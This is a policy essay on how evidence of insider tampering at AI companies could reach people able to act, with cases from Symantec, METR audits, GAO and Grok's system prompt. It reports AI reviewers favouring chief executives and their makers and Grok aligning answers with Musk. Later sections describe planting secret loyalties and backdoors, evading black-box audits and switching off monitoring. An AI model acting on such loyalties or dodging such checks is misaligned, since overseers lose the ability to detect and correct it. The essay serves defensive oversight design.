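If the company head asks an auditor to leave a gap out of his report and he agrees, the evidence has reached him and done no good. Whether evidence restrains an insider depends on who gets it. A recipient is useful only if all of the following are true:

1. The evidence reaches the recipient without the insider's permission.
2. The recipient can check that it is genuine and understand what it means.
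3. The recipient can convince other people whose help is needed.
4. The recipient can stop or penalise the insider, or knows someone who can.
5. The recipient is willing to use it.

These conditions don't all have to hold for the same person. An engineer may understand a log but need a judge, who can't read it, to issue an order. But each time the evidence changes hands, the insider gains time and another person to pressure.

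### Symantec

All five conditions eventually held in the case of Symantec, which in 2015 was one of the largest issuers of the certificates that authenticate websites. That September, Google found, in the public certificate logs, certificates for google.com that it had never requested. A Symantec subsidiary had issued them. Symantec dismissed the employees responsible and said they had made 23 improper certificates while testing. Google checked the logs again and found more within minutes. Symantec then admitted to issuing another 164 for existing web addresses and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered.

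Symantec could not hide the evidence from Google, because anyone can read the logs. It could not call the certificates forgeries either, because they carried its own signature. Google's engineers understood the evidence, and Google had a motive to act because it had been wronged. It also had the power to act, because it makes the Chrome browser and a certificate is useless if browsers reject it.

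Google first required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more improperly issued certificates in the logs, and Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated and misleading. Google had a conflict of interest because it was starting its own certificate authority, but others could check the record themselves. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did so and adopted a similar timetable. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert in 2017, and Chrome stopped accepting the last of the old certificates in October 2018.

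That was three years after the discovery. Much of the delay was to protect Symantec's customers, whose websites would have stopped working if browsers had rejected the certificates overnight. An AI company whose models run hospitals and banks would be at least as hard to cut off.

### A voter who can't prove the machine wrong

Some American polling places use ballot-marking devices, which print a paper ballot from the choices a voter makes on a touchscreen. Suppose a voter touches "Smith" and the machine prints "Jones". She may be certain that the machine changed her vote, but the poll worker can't tell whether it did, whether she touched the wrong name, or whether she is lying. He can give her a fresh ballot, which corrects her vote but doesn't help voters who never checked theirs.

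The computer scientists Andrew Appel and Richard DeMillo and the statistician Philip Stark argue that ballot-marking devices are neither contestable nor defensible, and they prefer ballots that voters mark by hand. They call a voting system contestable if, whenever an error in its software changes the outcome, it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. They call it defensible if, whenever the outcome is correct, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is correct, despite any malfunctions.

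An engineer who sees the head of the company alter a model is in the same position as the voter if there is no outside record. The board has only his word against hers. An outside copy of the access record makes the dispute contestable, because he can point to the entry. It also makes an honest leader's position defensible, because she can show that nobody opened the files that night. Directors hesitate to accuse a chief executive partly because they might be wrong, so they could raise the question sooner if an innocent executive could clear herself quickly.

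### Directors and employees

Giving the evidence only to the board may not be enough, even though the board usually has the formal power to dismiss the company head. Most of what directors know about the company comes from her, and many of them are her friends. Even a board that is willing to act may not be able to convince anyone else.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but published no evidence. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and within five days the company agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. They had the authority to remove him, whether or not they were right to, but they could not make the removal last. Evidence that the staff could have read and checked might have changed that, though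 it might also have supported the staff's view that he should return.

Employees are better placed to see what happens inside a company, since they work there and don't need anyone's permission to notice it. AI is eroding this advantage, because employees can't report work that none of them has seen. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the evaluator Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), describes how companies are passing research work and its review to AI agents. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to review, this would take nearly two years at that rate, though staff could presumably read faster in an emergency.

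### What happens to whistleblowers

An employee who sees something wrong must decide whether to report it. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. At least nine in ten of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and most of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives.

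Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the ranges allow for cases where the sources were unclear). Between 20 and 30 per cent unjustly lost their jobs, and at least 13 per cent received death threats. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually went outside it, which suggests that internal recipients often failed them.

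These figures describe people who succeeded and became well known. The sample has nobody who reported a problem and was ignored, and nobody who kept quiet, so it can't be used to estimate the odds for an engineer deciding whether to report. It is better evidence of what worried those who came forward. At least 43 per cent worried about retaliation, and at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. A recipient with no power to act will therefore tend to receive less evidence.

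Money had some influence in 27 per cent of the cases, and moral reasons in at least 87 per cent. These figures are weak evidence of what rewards could do, because only four of the 30 cases involved a channel that could have paid. Beri and Baker cite experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report, and they recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent.

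The size of the penalty limits any reward paid as a share of it. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent reward would be at most $300,000. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, uses self-reported figures to put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares. The largest possible reward for a single violation would therefore be less than seven months' pay, for someone who may never work in the industry again. Beri and Baker do say that both penalties and rewards should be larger where the stakes are higher.

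An office that pays rewards will also get many useless tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 employees review them. If 40 people share the work, each has more than 600 tips a year, and a true report about a company head could go unread for weeks.

Whistleblowing is slow in other ways too. At least two-thirds of the people in the sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is quick for a fraud that lasts for years but can be far too late to stop a takeover that lasts three days. According to Ganz and Koch, the EU's whistleblowing directive gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond to its substance. In the model of deterrence, whistleblowers therefore mostly raise *r*, the chance of punishment afterwards. They also raise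 *d*, the chance of exposure in time, when the plot is long, as a project to train a secret loyalty into a model might be.

### What the law protects

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies. The section forbids retaliation against workers who report a violation of the law to the government or within their company. It does not protect workers who report a danger that breaks no law.

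SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Ganz and Koch object that the law counts only certain routes to such a catastrophe, and it isn't clear that a model with a secret loyalty would always qualify. The law also protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. That probably excludes an administrator told by the company head to delete the access record. He would have to rely on the Labor Code, which would protect him only if he reasonably believed the deletion was illegal. It's uncertain whether he could if she only wants to deceive her own board.

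Contracts can further discourage an employee from speaking out. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to either promise never to criticise the company or give up shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms, but LawAI points out that the law that allowed them has not changed. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but few people will want to risk their savings on that.

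Ganz and Koch propose voiding any agreement that stops an employee from making a protected report. They would also presume that a dismissal within 90 days of a report is retaliation, compensate whistleblowers for lost shares, and let foreign employees stay in the country while they pursue a claim. They add that having an agency with the power to act on reports is at least as important as protecting whistleblowers.

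### An evaluator who needs permission

Outside evaluators can understand evidence that most directors could not, but they usually need the company's consent to see it. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other AI developers.

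In return, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see that something was redacted and roughly what kind of thing it was, but they still can't check METR's reasoning against the evidence. METR had the expertise to understand the evidence, but it needed Anthropic's permission to see it and had little more than its reputation to convince the public.

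An evaluator's access can also shrink during an assessment. Pistillo and colleagues note that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but the assessment no longer included this check by the end. They conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run.

The assessment did reveal a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it was more reassuring than the private one. Outsiders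 learned of the difference because METR had read both versions and was free to disclose it.

METR has been willing to disagree with a company that gives it access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had written that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Heavy redaction is also not universal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found no important redactions other than those it marked.

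All of this happened at companies that had chosen to cooperate. A company head with something to hide can decline the next assessment, and an evaluator cannot insist. Some companies openly reserve that choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which says the company "may" give government agencies unredacted documents and "may" notify law enforcement of an imminent threat "if we determine it is warranted". If the person who makes that decision is the source of the threat, they can choose not to report it.

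### Officials whom a president can dismiss, or an agency refuse

Each large federal agency in the United States has an inspector general, who can read its records without an invitation and report to Congress. On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email. He had not given Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. Eight sued, and in September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law. She declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

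The inspectors were dismissed openly, in breach of a clear rule. A court confirmed the breach eight months later, but the inspectors stayed out of office. A notice period can give Congress warning that evidence is about to lose its recipient, but only Congress can act on that warning.

Only Congress, not the president, can remove the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), who serves a 15-year term, but agencies can still refuse to answer the office. Daily Herald's *Agencies won't hand over records for an investigation* describes GAO's inquiry into how DOGE staff had used sensitive government databases, drawing on emails that The Washington Post reviewed. The Department of Health and Human Services supplied many documents but would not provide screenshots or a routine walk-through that would have let auditors confirm what access DOGE staff had. When GAO offered ways to protect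 confidential material, a department lawyer replied that the department's "position has not changed" and that it wanted to close the matter. The department told reporters that it had been responsive and provided extensive information.

Other agencies replied slowly or not at all. Some said they lacked authority to answer because Democrats had requested the inquiry and Republicans chaired the committees. This was a weak reason, since the law allows GAO to take on work for members of either party, but it still delayed the auditors.

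GAO found that the Treasury had given a DOGE employee access to the government's payment systems without following its own security rules. But GAO had to ask agencies for evidence, and some refused. An outside firm that receives every log entry within seconds doesn't need to make requests that an agency could stall. If the agency stops sending entries, the firm knows when they stopped and already has everything sent before then.

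Legislators have the same difficulty unless they hold a majority. In the US Congress the majority generally controls subpoenas, so members of the president's party often decide whether the opposition can compel an answer. Judges are harder to remove than inspectors and can compel almost anyone to answer, but they have to wait until someone with the right to sue brings a case.

### Telling everyone or telling a regulator

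Publishing the evidence avoids many of these problems. No official can suppress it, and everyone learns it at the same time, so it becomes common knowledge. Symantec's certificates were suitable for publication because a certificate contains almost nothing secret.

An AI company's access records may reveal research methods, employees' names and the weak points in its security. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers put what they tell regulators about insider threats in a confidential annex, since publishing the defences would help the next malicious insider get around them. This is sensible against an engineer who wants to steal a model, but it protects very little against the company head, who already knows the defences. It also means that the fewest people will read the part of the report that most concerns her.

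The law also gives insiders a reason to take evidence to officials. LawAI explains that federal law protects someone who reveals a trade secret to report a suspected crime only if they do so in confidence to an official or a lawyer, which rules out going to a journalist. Ganz and Koch, who otherwise want broad protection, advise against protecting disclosures to the public because American law has no precedent for it.

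A regulator who receives a confidential report can keep it quiet out of friendship, fear or the hope of a job. Sometimes rules also limit what the regulator can disclose. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing (2024)* cites confidentiality duties in European financial regulation, which allow officials to disclose what firms tell them only in summaries that don't identify individual firms. Such a rule would suit statistics about the AI industry but not a warning that a particular chief executive had altered a model.

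The company could publish part of the evidence and keep the rest confidential. For example, it could send the full record to the regulator and publish the record's hash on the same day. The public would learn no secrets but would know that the record existed and when the regulator got it. If a copy later leaked, a newspaper could check it against the published hash, and the company head couldn't dismiss a matching copy as a forgery. The regulator could also publish how many tampering alerts it had received and how many it had closed, so that it would at least have to explain any it had left open for a long time.

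### Sending it to several recipients

In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought would ideally have AI companies make public what their AI can do, who uses it and for what. Where secrecy is necessary, it wants them to share this information with many of their employees, executive branch officials, several legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. Where possible, it would add academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists. Auditors should see enough to confirm that what a company shares is accurate and that its redactions are justified, which would answer the main doubt about a heavily redacted assessment.

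Forethought's general reason for a long list is that more people can then notice a danger and intervene, which is also a good reason to include all major parties. Members of a leader's own party may lose their seats if she loses power, so they have a motive to find the evidence unconvincing. Her opponents have a motive to read it closely but also to exaggerate it, so other people must be able to check it. Every party can expect to be in opposition some day, so they might all agree to the arrangement before anyone knows whom it will embarrass.

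More recipients also means more leaks. Suppose each has an independent 40 per cent chance of acting on good evidence and a 2 per cent chance of leaking a valuable secret:

| Recipients | Chance that at least one acts | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% |
| 3 | 78% | 6% |
| 5 | 92% | 10% |
| 10 | 99% | 18% |

With these invented numbers, going from one recipient to five more than doubles the chance of action and adds eight points to the risk of a leak. Going from five to ten adds about as much risk again but raises the chance of action much less. The middle column assumes that recipients act independently. Five officials appointed by the same president may behave like one official, but their chances of a careless leak still add up. Five recipients who owe their positions to different people are therefore better than ten who owe theirs to the same person.

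Forethought's list doesn't include rival companies. They would understand the evidence better than almost anyone and would be eager to use it. But they would also learn their competitor's methods, and the public would suspect their motives, as some people suspected Google's. A rival could safely act as a witness for the log, since a witness signs summaries and never reads the entries. It could also refuse to do business with a company whose log had failed a check.

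Foreign governments have a great advantage as recipients because the company head's friends at home can't dismiss their officials. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop other models and how they protect it. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Most leading developers are American, so for them the AI Office is already a foreign recipient. It has some power, because the EU can fine a company or restrict its model on the European market. But it can't enter an office in San Francisco and restore a backup. A foreign government that learns an American model has a hidden flaw may also prefer to exploit the flaw.

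### Power to stop a company

Most of the recipients so far can embarrass or sue a company head but cannot stop her quickly. Several proposals from 2026 would change what evaluators can see or what the government can do.

Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a standard for what companies must disclose about handing research over to AI. Companies would report confidentially to the government, in published safety reports, or both, and independent assessors would check their claims. One suggested measure is how long staff take to review and fix a problem after a monitor flags it. A sudden rise could show officials that the reviewers were overwhelmed. The standard would give the government warning of such problems but would not by itself give anyone the power to intervene.

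In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Evaluators who worked there every day would depend much less on what the company chose to show them, provided the company head couldn't remove them. They would still have to persuade an official to act.

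According to Pistillo and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give emergency authority to the Secretary of Commerce, and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. An emergency order could be fast enough to matter in a takeover that lasts days. Having to persuade a judge first would take up some of that time, although courts can issue urgent orders within hours.

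The danger is that the president can fire either secretary at will. This hardly matters against a rogue company head. But a president who wanted an AI company's obedience could have a secretary threaten to shut it down, and a company head allied with the president could expect never to receive a shutdown order. One compromise would let a secretary act at once but require the secretary to send the evidence to both parties' leaders in Congress the same day. The order would lapse after a week unless a court confirmed it. This would restrain a secretary who acts without good reason, but it wouldn't help if a secretary refused to act.

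### If the insider heads the government

A head of government can dismiss inspectors, instruct agencies to refuse auditors, and appoint the officials who hold emergency powers. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains that the companies that supply the AI are poorly placed to provide oversight instead, because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. They may therefore have no record of what their models did. Legislatures often lack access to the systems and the expertise to understand them.

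The recipients who remain are those whose jobs the leader doesn't control. In the United States they include federal judges (who serve for life), opposition members of Congress, and state attorneys general (most of whom answer to their own voters). State prosecutors can bring charges that a president cannot pardon, although they may struggle to get federal records. Only Congress can remove a president, and this takes two-thirds of the Senate, so evidence that convinces only the opposition will not be enough. South Korea's parliament impeached President Yoon because some members of his own party voted with the opposition.

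Foreign governments are less help here than they are against a company. They may well believe the evidence, as they did when North Korea removed its seals, but still have no response they are willing to use.

The press and the voters can act on what they know without any official's cooperation, but they can't demand records, and they can act only if the next election is still free. For them, the evidence has to be public early, before publishing it seems necessary. A legislature could require that hashes of the government's AI logs be published every day and that members of all parties hold encrypted copies of the logs, with the key split among several members so that no one party could open the logs or keep them closed. The legislature should pass such a law before any leader has a reason to object to it, because a president who objects can veto it.

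## What can be made evident inside an AI company

Even a recipient whom nobody can dismiss needs evidence to examine. If the company head alters a finished model, a simple check will find the changed file. But if she has the model trained to serve her from the start, every file may match its record.

### How a company head might do it

Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation loyal to her. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and a government might eventually install one of these systems in its offices or armed forces. The military would test it first, but by then the system might be good at passing tests. In April 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because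 the technical work required was so extensive. It is concerned about companies where AI has taken over that work.

Banerjee and Aarne start from the broader goal of AI integrity, keeping AI systems free from secret or unauthorised modifications. The word "secret" is needed because a company head can authorise her own changes. They think crude political bias is fairly easy to detect, since it shows up whenever someone asks about politics. A backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only after a specific trigger, is harder to find. A model that schemes for someone without a trigger would be the hardest to find, though they judged that current models weren't yet capable of this. They also think foreign states are more likely attackers than insiders. That affects the choice of safeguards, because a foreign spy can't order a reviewer to approve a change.

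In October 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, published a scenario in which a chief executive fears that the government will take control of his company. He has private use of a model that follows any instruction and keeps no logs. He claims to be running a confidential investigation into insider threats and gets a few compliant employees to give him the access he lacks. With some of the monitoring switched off, he uses the model to make the company's next AI system secretly loyal to him.

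His conversations with the model left no evidence. The employees saw his request, but the pretext made it look like security work, so it wasn't an overt act. The monitoring systems sent their alarms to the security and alignment teams, where the employees who helped him worked. A government committee later took away his special access, but the AI was already loyal to him. Rival companies then inspected the AI with their own systems and found nothing, because it was more capable than those systems.

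Members of the group guess that there is a 2 to 20 per cent chance that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. This would also require a power-hungry executive, a company far ahead of its rivals, and AI whose goals are easier to set than to check. The group acknowledges that the executive can't check the goals either, so he might be helping a system that will later turn on him, which could deter a cautious person.

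### Five kinds of trace

An executive who tried this could leave traces in several places:

| Subject | What a trace could show | Who could hold it | What the company head could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | The model changed after someone recorded its fingerprint | The board, an auditor, a government customer | Record the fingerprint of a model that is already loyal to her |
| Training data and code | What went into the model and who approved it | An auditor; outsiders could hold hashes | Choose compliant reviewers |
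| Models without safeguards | Who used them and for what | An auditor who answers to the board | Demand an exemption from logging |
| Behaviour rules and system prompts | Which instructions changed, and when | The public | Publish one version and use another |
| Computing power | Which project used how many chips | An auditor, or the firm that rents out the chips | Charge the work to an innocent-sounding project |

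A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Forethought proposes hashing the weights immediately after training and saving the resulting fingerprint in several safe places. Anyone who holds the fingerprint can then detect whether someone has replaced the approved model with another. The check has to cover the copy that is running, because if the company head's own staff do the checking, they can hash the approved file while customers use a different one. A government that runs the model on its own machines can calculate the hash itself.

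Companies also replace their models for legitimate reasons, so a new fingerprint is hard to interpret without a record of why the model changed. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each release, and they want an independent check that the released model matches the approved one. The log should record the approvals, the tests and how the model is supposed to behave, so that a later investigator can compare the intended behaviour with the actual behaviour.

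For training data, they recommend storage that nobody can overwrite and a record of every change and filter. The record should give the source and date of web text and name the model that produced any AI-generated text. Forethought adds that different human teams should control different stages of development, even when AI could do all the work, and that several people should review all the code. The company head would then have to deceive or recruit more people.

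Proving that the recorded data produced the finished model is much harder. The weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed fingerprint to check them against. An auditor could repeat the training and compare the results, but today's training runs generally don't give exactly the same result twice. Saving every intermediate version of a model with a trillion two-byte weights, trained in 100,000 steps, would take 200,000 terabytes for the weights alone. Saving every thousandth version would take 200 terabytes. If training were exactly repeatable, an auditor could then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches between saved versions.

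Companies keep versions of their models without safeguards for testing and research. Forethought suggests logging all use of these versions, requiring several people's permission, or not creating them at all. It says executives may demand unmonitored access on grounds such as productivity or legal liability. The board should therefore hear about every exemption from logging and who has it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends telling regulators how many people can use versions with weaker safeguards, but regulators couldn't tell from that number whether the chief executive is one of them.

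*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that defenders need to monitor only conversations between people and AI, not everything the models produce. This would save a great deal of work, and it is presumably enough because a person who wants a secret loyalty has to ask for it at some point. The approach fails if that person has even one model whose use isn't logged, as the executive in the scenario did. Staff can also create such a model by retraining an ordinary one, which they routinely do for research, so the log has to cover training jobs as well.

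Records of computing use can reveal a large secret project but are likely to miss a small one. Suppose a company's total use varies by 2 per cent from week to week. A hidden project that uses 0.1 per cent won't show in the total, though it might appear in accounts that assign every hour of chip time to a named person and purpose. A short retraining job could use far less than that. A team of thousands of AI researchers working for the company head would be harder to hide.

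### Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is the written instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. Someone can change it in minutes without altering the weights, so the model's fingerprint stays the same. During 2025, xAI had repeated trouble with the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

In February, users noticed a new line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could see the line because xAI let them read the prompt. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin told them that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that Musk wasn't involved, Fortune (2025) reported. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, according to The Independent.

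Grok's answers revealed the next change. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody altered the prompt of the version that replies to posts on the social network X. For several hours it made claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* called the change in its opinions impossible to ignore. A subtler instruction might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

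xAI called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had got around the company's review process. It did not say who was responsible, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* noted. IT-Online lists the measures it announced: it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The published prompts would let outsiders see what had changed. They wouldn't show whether a junior employee or a senior executive had ordered it.

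The published record soon proved incomplete. In July Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a prompt that told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this text was missing from xAI's published prompt history. The company updated that history by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. That would prevent accidental omissions, but to prevent deliberate ones, Grok's servers would also have to reject any prompt missing from the public record, under a rule that the head of the company could not change.

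That month, users also found that when they asked Grok 4 what it thought, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI said that no instruction had caused this, and that the model knew which company had made it and reasoned from there. The company added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis, and Willison linked to the published change. A complete history of the prompt would not have revealed this behaviour beforehand.

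People know this much about Grok's prompt partly because xAI let them read it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems. Outsiders would have had a harder time detecting similar changes at those companies.

### Honest records of dishonest training

A prompt is written in ordinary language, but a loyalty that comes from training is spread through the weights, and the records of that training may look normal. Suppose the company head has a small team add 50,000 conversations to the last stage of training and describe them as examples of helpful behaviour. Two reviewers read a sample and approve it, and the log records their approval. The finished model matches its fingerprint, which shows only that nobody has changed the model since the fingerprint was taken.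 These records are all genuine, but none of them shows that the model is now loyal to her.

An auditor might hope to discover the loyalty by questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, using small open models they had trained to encourage users to take extreme, harmful actions that would help one particular politician, but only if the user already held suitable extreme views. The models did so in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger the behaviour, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations not meant to trigger it.

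The researchers then tried five ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty, with 30 answers for each. Questions that didn't draw on knowledge of the politician's identity never revealed it, even when the questioner knew what triggered the behaviour. With the politician's name, the best technique revealed it in 17 per cent of one model's answers. Another model, whose training data contained only about 3 per cent harmful examples, revealed nothing in 150 answers even when the questioner knew the name. Even a low rate could be useful, since a single confirmed answer would justify an investigation. However, the researchers confirmed each answer against a description of the behaviour they had trained, which a real auditor would not have.

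An auditor worried about insiders can at least guess whom a model might serve, such as the company head, her closest allies or the head of government. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that the number of plausible beneficiaries is small enough to search. An audit should therefore ask about each of them by name. A clean result would be only mildly reassuring, because the loyalty in the experiment often stayed hidden.

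Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 random conversations from each set of data, and it identified harmful examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, or about three conversations per sample, though less precisely. At 0.03 per cent, a sample of 100 would have a 97 per cent chance of containing none. A sample of 10,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one, but the monitor would still have to pick it out from thousands of harmless conversations.

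The harmful examples in that experiment openly encouraged extremism, but Banerjee and Aarne describe research in which disguised examples got past an AI judge that had full details of the attack. They think investigators might find the data responsible for a behaviour more easily once they know what the behaviour is. That is a good reason to keep training data for years, even if nobody can recognise a problem in it today.

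Auditors can also examine the weights, which often reveals backdoors that questioning misses. But *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that auditors examining a model's internals may find it difficult to tell loyalty to a company head from extensive knowledge about her. For now, no combination of these checks can certify that a model was trained honestly. They make it more likely that a loyalty leaves evidence that an auditor can find, especially if the company head had to add it in a hurry or with help.

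### AI systems that review the logs

People can't read all of a company's training data and access records, so AI systems will have to review most of them. If a reviewing system is loyal to the company head, it can ignore whatever she wants hidden. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 corrupted training examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter. The reviewing system therefore needs its own fingerprint and training records, and people other than the company head should control it.

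Even without tampering, an AI reviewer may favour the chief executive. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight leading models from different laboratories recommended investments for an invented company. The models could see a document showing that the chief executive's bonus depended on reaching a profit target, and the researchers varied whether the company was on course to reach it. The results suggest that the models made choices to benefit the chief executive personally. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports a related bias in some AI systems, which play down controversies about the companies that made them. Both results are reasons to test a reviewer before trusting it with the chief executive's records, though neither concerns access logs.

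A board could test whether the reviewer favors the company head by showing it 200 suspicious entries twice, once with a junior engineer's name and once with hers. If it flags 180 entries under the engineer's name but only 140 under hers, it is too lenient towards her. Replacing names with numbers before the review might remove much of the bias, though her job may still be obvious from what she has access to.

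Using another company's model offers some protection against a planted loyalty, because a company head who corrupts her own model usually can't corrupt a competitor's. But it may not prevent deference to the boss, which *Loyalty Capture* attributes to the reporting relationship. If that's the cause, the reviewer should take instructions from the auditor and report its findings to the auditor. The company would also have to run the competitor's model on machines that the auditor controls, so that the logs don't go back to the competitor.

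In the AI Futures Project's scenario, rivals' systems failed because they had to find a hidden loyalty in a more capable AI. Noticing that someone opened a model's files without approval takes far less skill. A weaker but independent system may therefore be good enough to monitor access logs, even if it can't detect a hidden loyalty in the model.

### Internal audit and outside assurance

Large companies usually have an internal audit department that checks whether their controls work and reports to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose adapting this to AI companies. The auditors would examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and logging), and how the company makes decisions, including who can override a control. The paper's authors found little evidence that outside checks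 on AI companies covered decision-making.

An audit of override powers is cheap because it relies mostly on documents and interviews, and its findings stay accurate longer than those of a model test. It would be especially useful against a company head because the auditor could list every way one person can suspend logging, and the board could remove those powers before anyone used them. But documents can be misleading. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written risk policies but hadn't fixed known security flaws, which attackers then used. An auditor should therefore test the controls as well as read about them.

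Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing the audit department. The company's own employees know its systems and keep its secrets, but outsiders may doubt that they can judge their own company impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may also want to sell the company consulting services, and it must either receive sensitive information or work without it. Gomez and colleagues think a mixed arrangement, with a chief auditor inside the company and outside specialists for particular reviews, is the most flexible. It would protect against the company's head only if the board, rather than the head, appoints the chief auditor and sets their pay.

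Companies typically audit even high-risk areas only once a year, while leading AI developers release major models about every 110 days, so three releases could pass between audits. Gomez and colleagues also describe special reviews that take six to eight weeks. That might be fast enough for a plot that depends on months of training, but not for one that takes three days. Automated auditing could run continuously, but someone would still have to audit the automated system.

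Forethought recommends testing all the safeguards together by having a team try to gain unauthorised access to models without safeguards and insert a secret loyalty. To simulate an attack by the company head, the team would need her powers as well as technical skill. With her agreement and the board's, it could ask employees for unusual access in her name and count how many report the request. In the scenario, she needed only a few employees to comply quietly.

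Developers have so far disclosed little that would reassure a board about senior insiders. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 says that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" for its ASL-3 security standard, as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. That guide recommends reporting how many people have each kind of access, whether the company logs all use of its internal models, and which operations need several people's approval. None of its insider-threat indicators specifically covers whether a chief executive can waive these controls. A regulator could add that question in one line, and a false answer would be useful evidence later.

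### Slower work, watched staff and leaked secrets

A competitor or foreign government might steal any copy of a training record kept outside the company. Hashes avoid this problem, but an auditor can't learn from them what the data contained. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting auditors see the most sensitive material only for a limited time, in a secure room or on monitored machines. This reduces leaks, but if the company head's staff run the room, they can control what the auditor sees.

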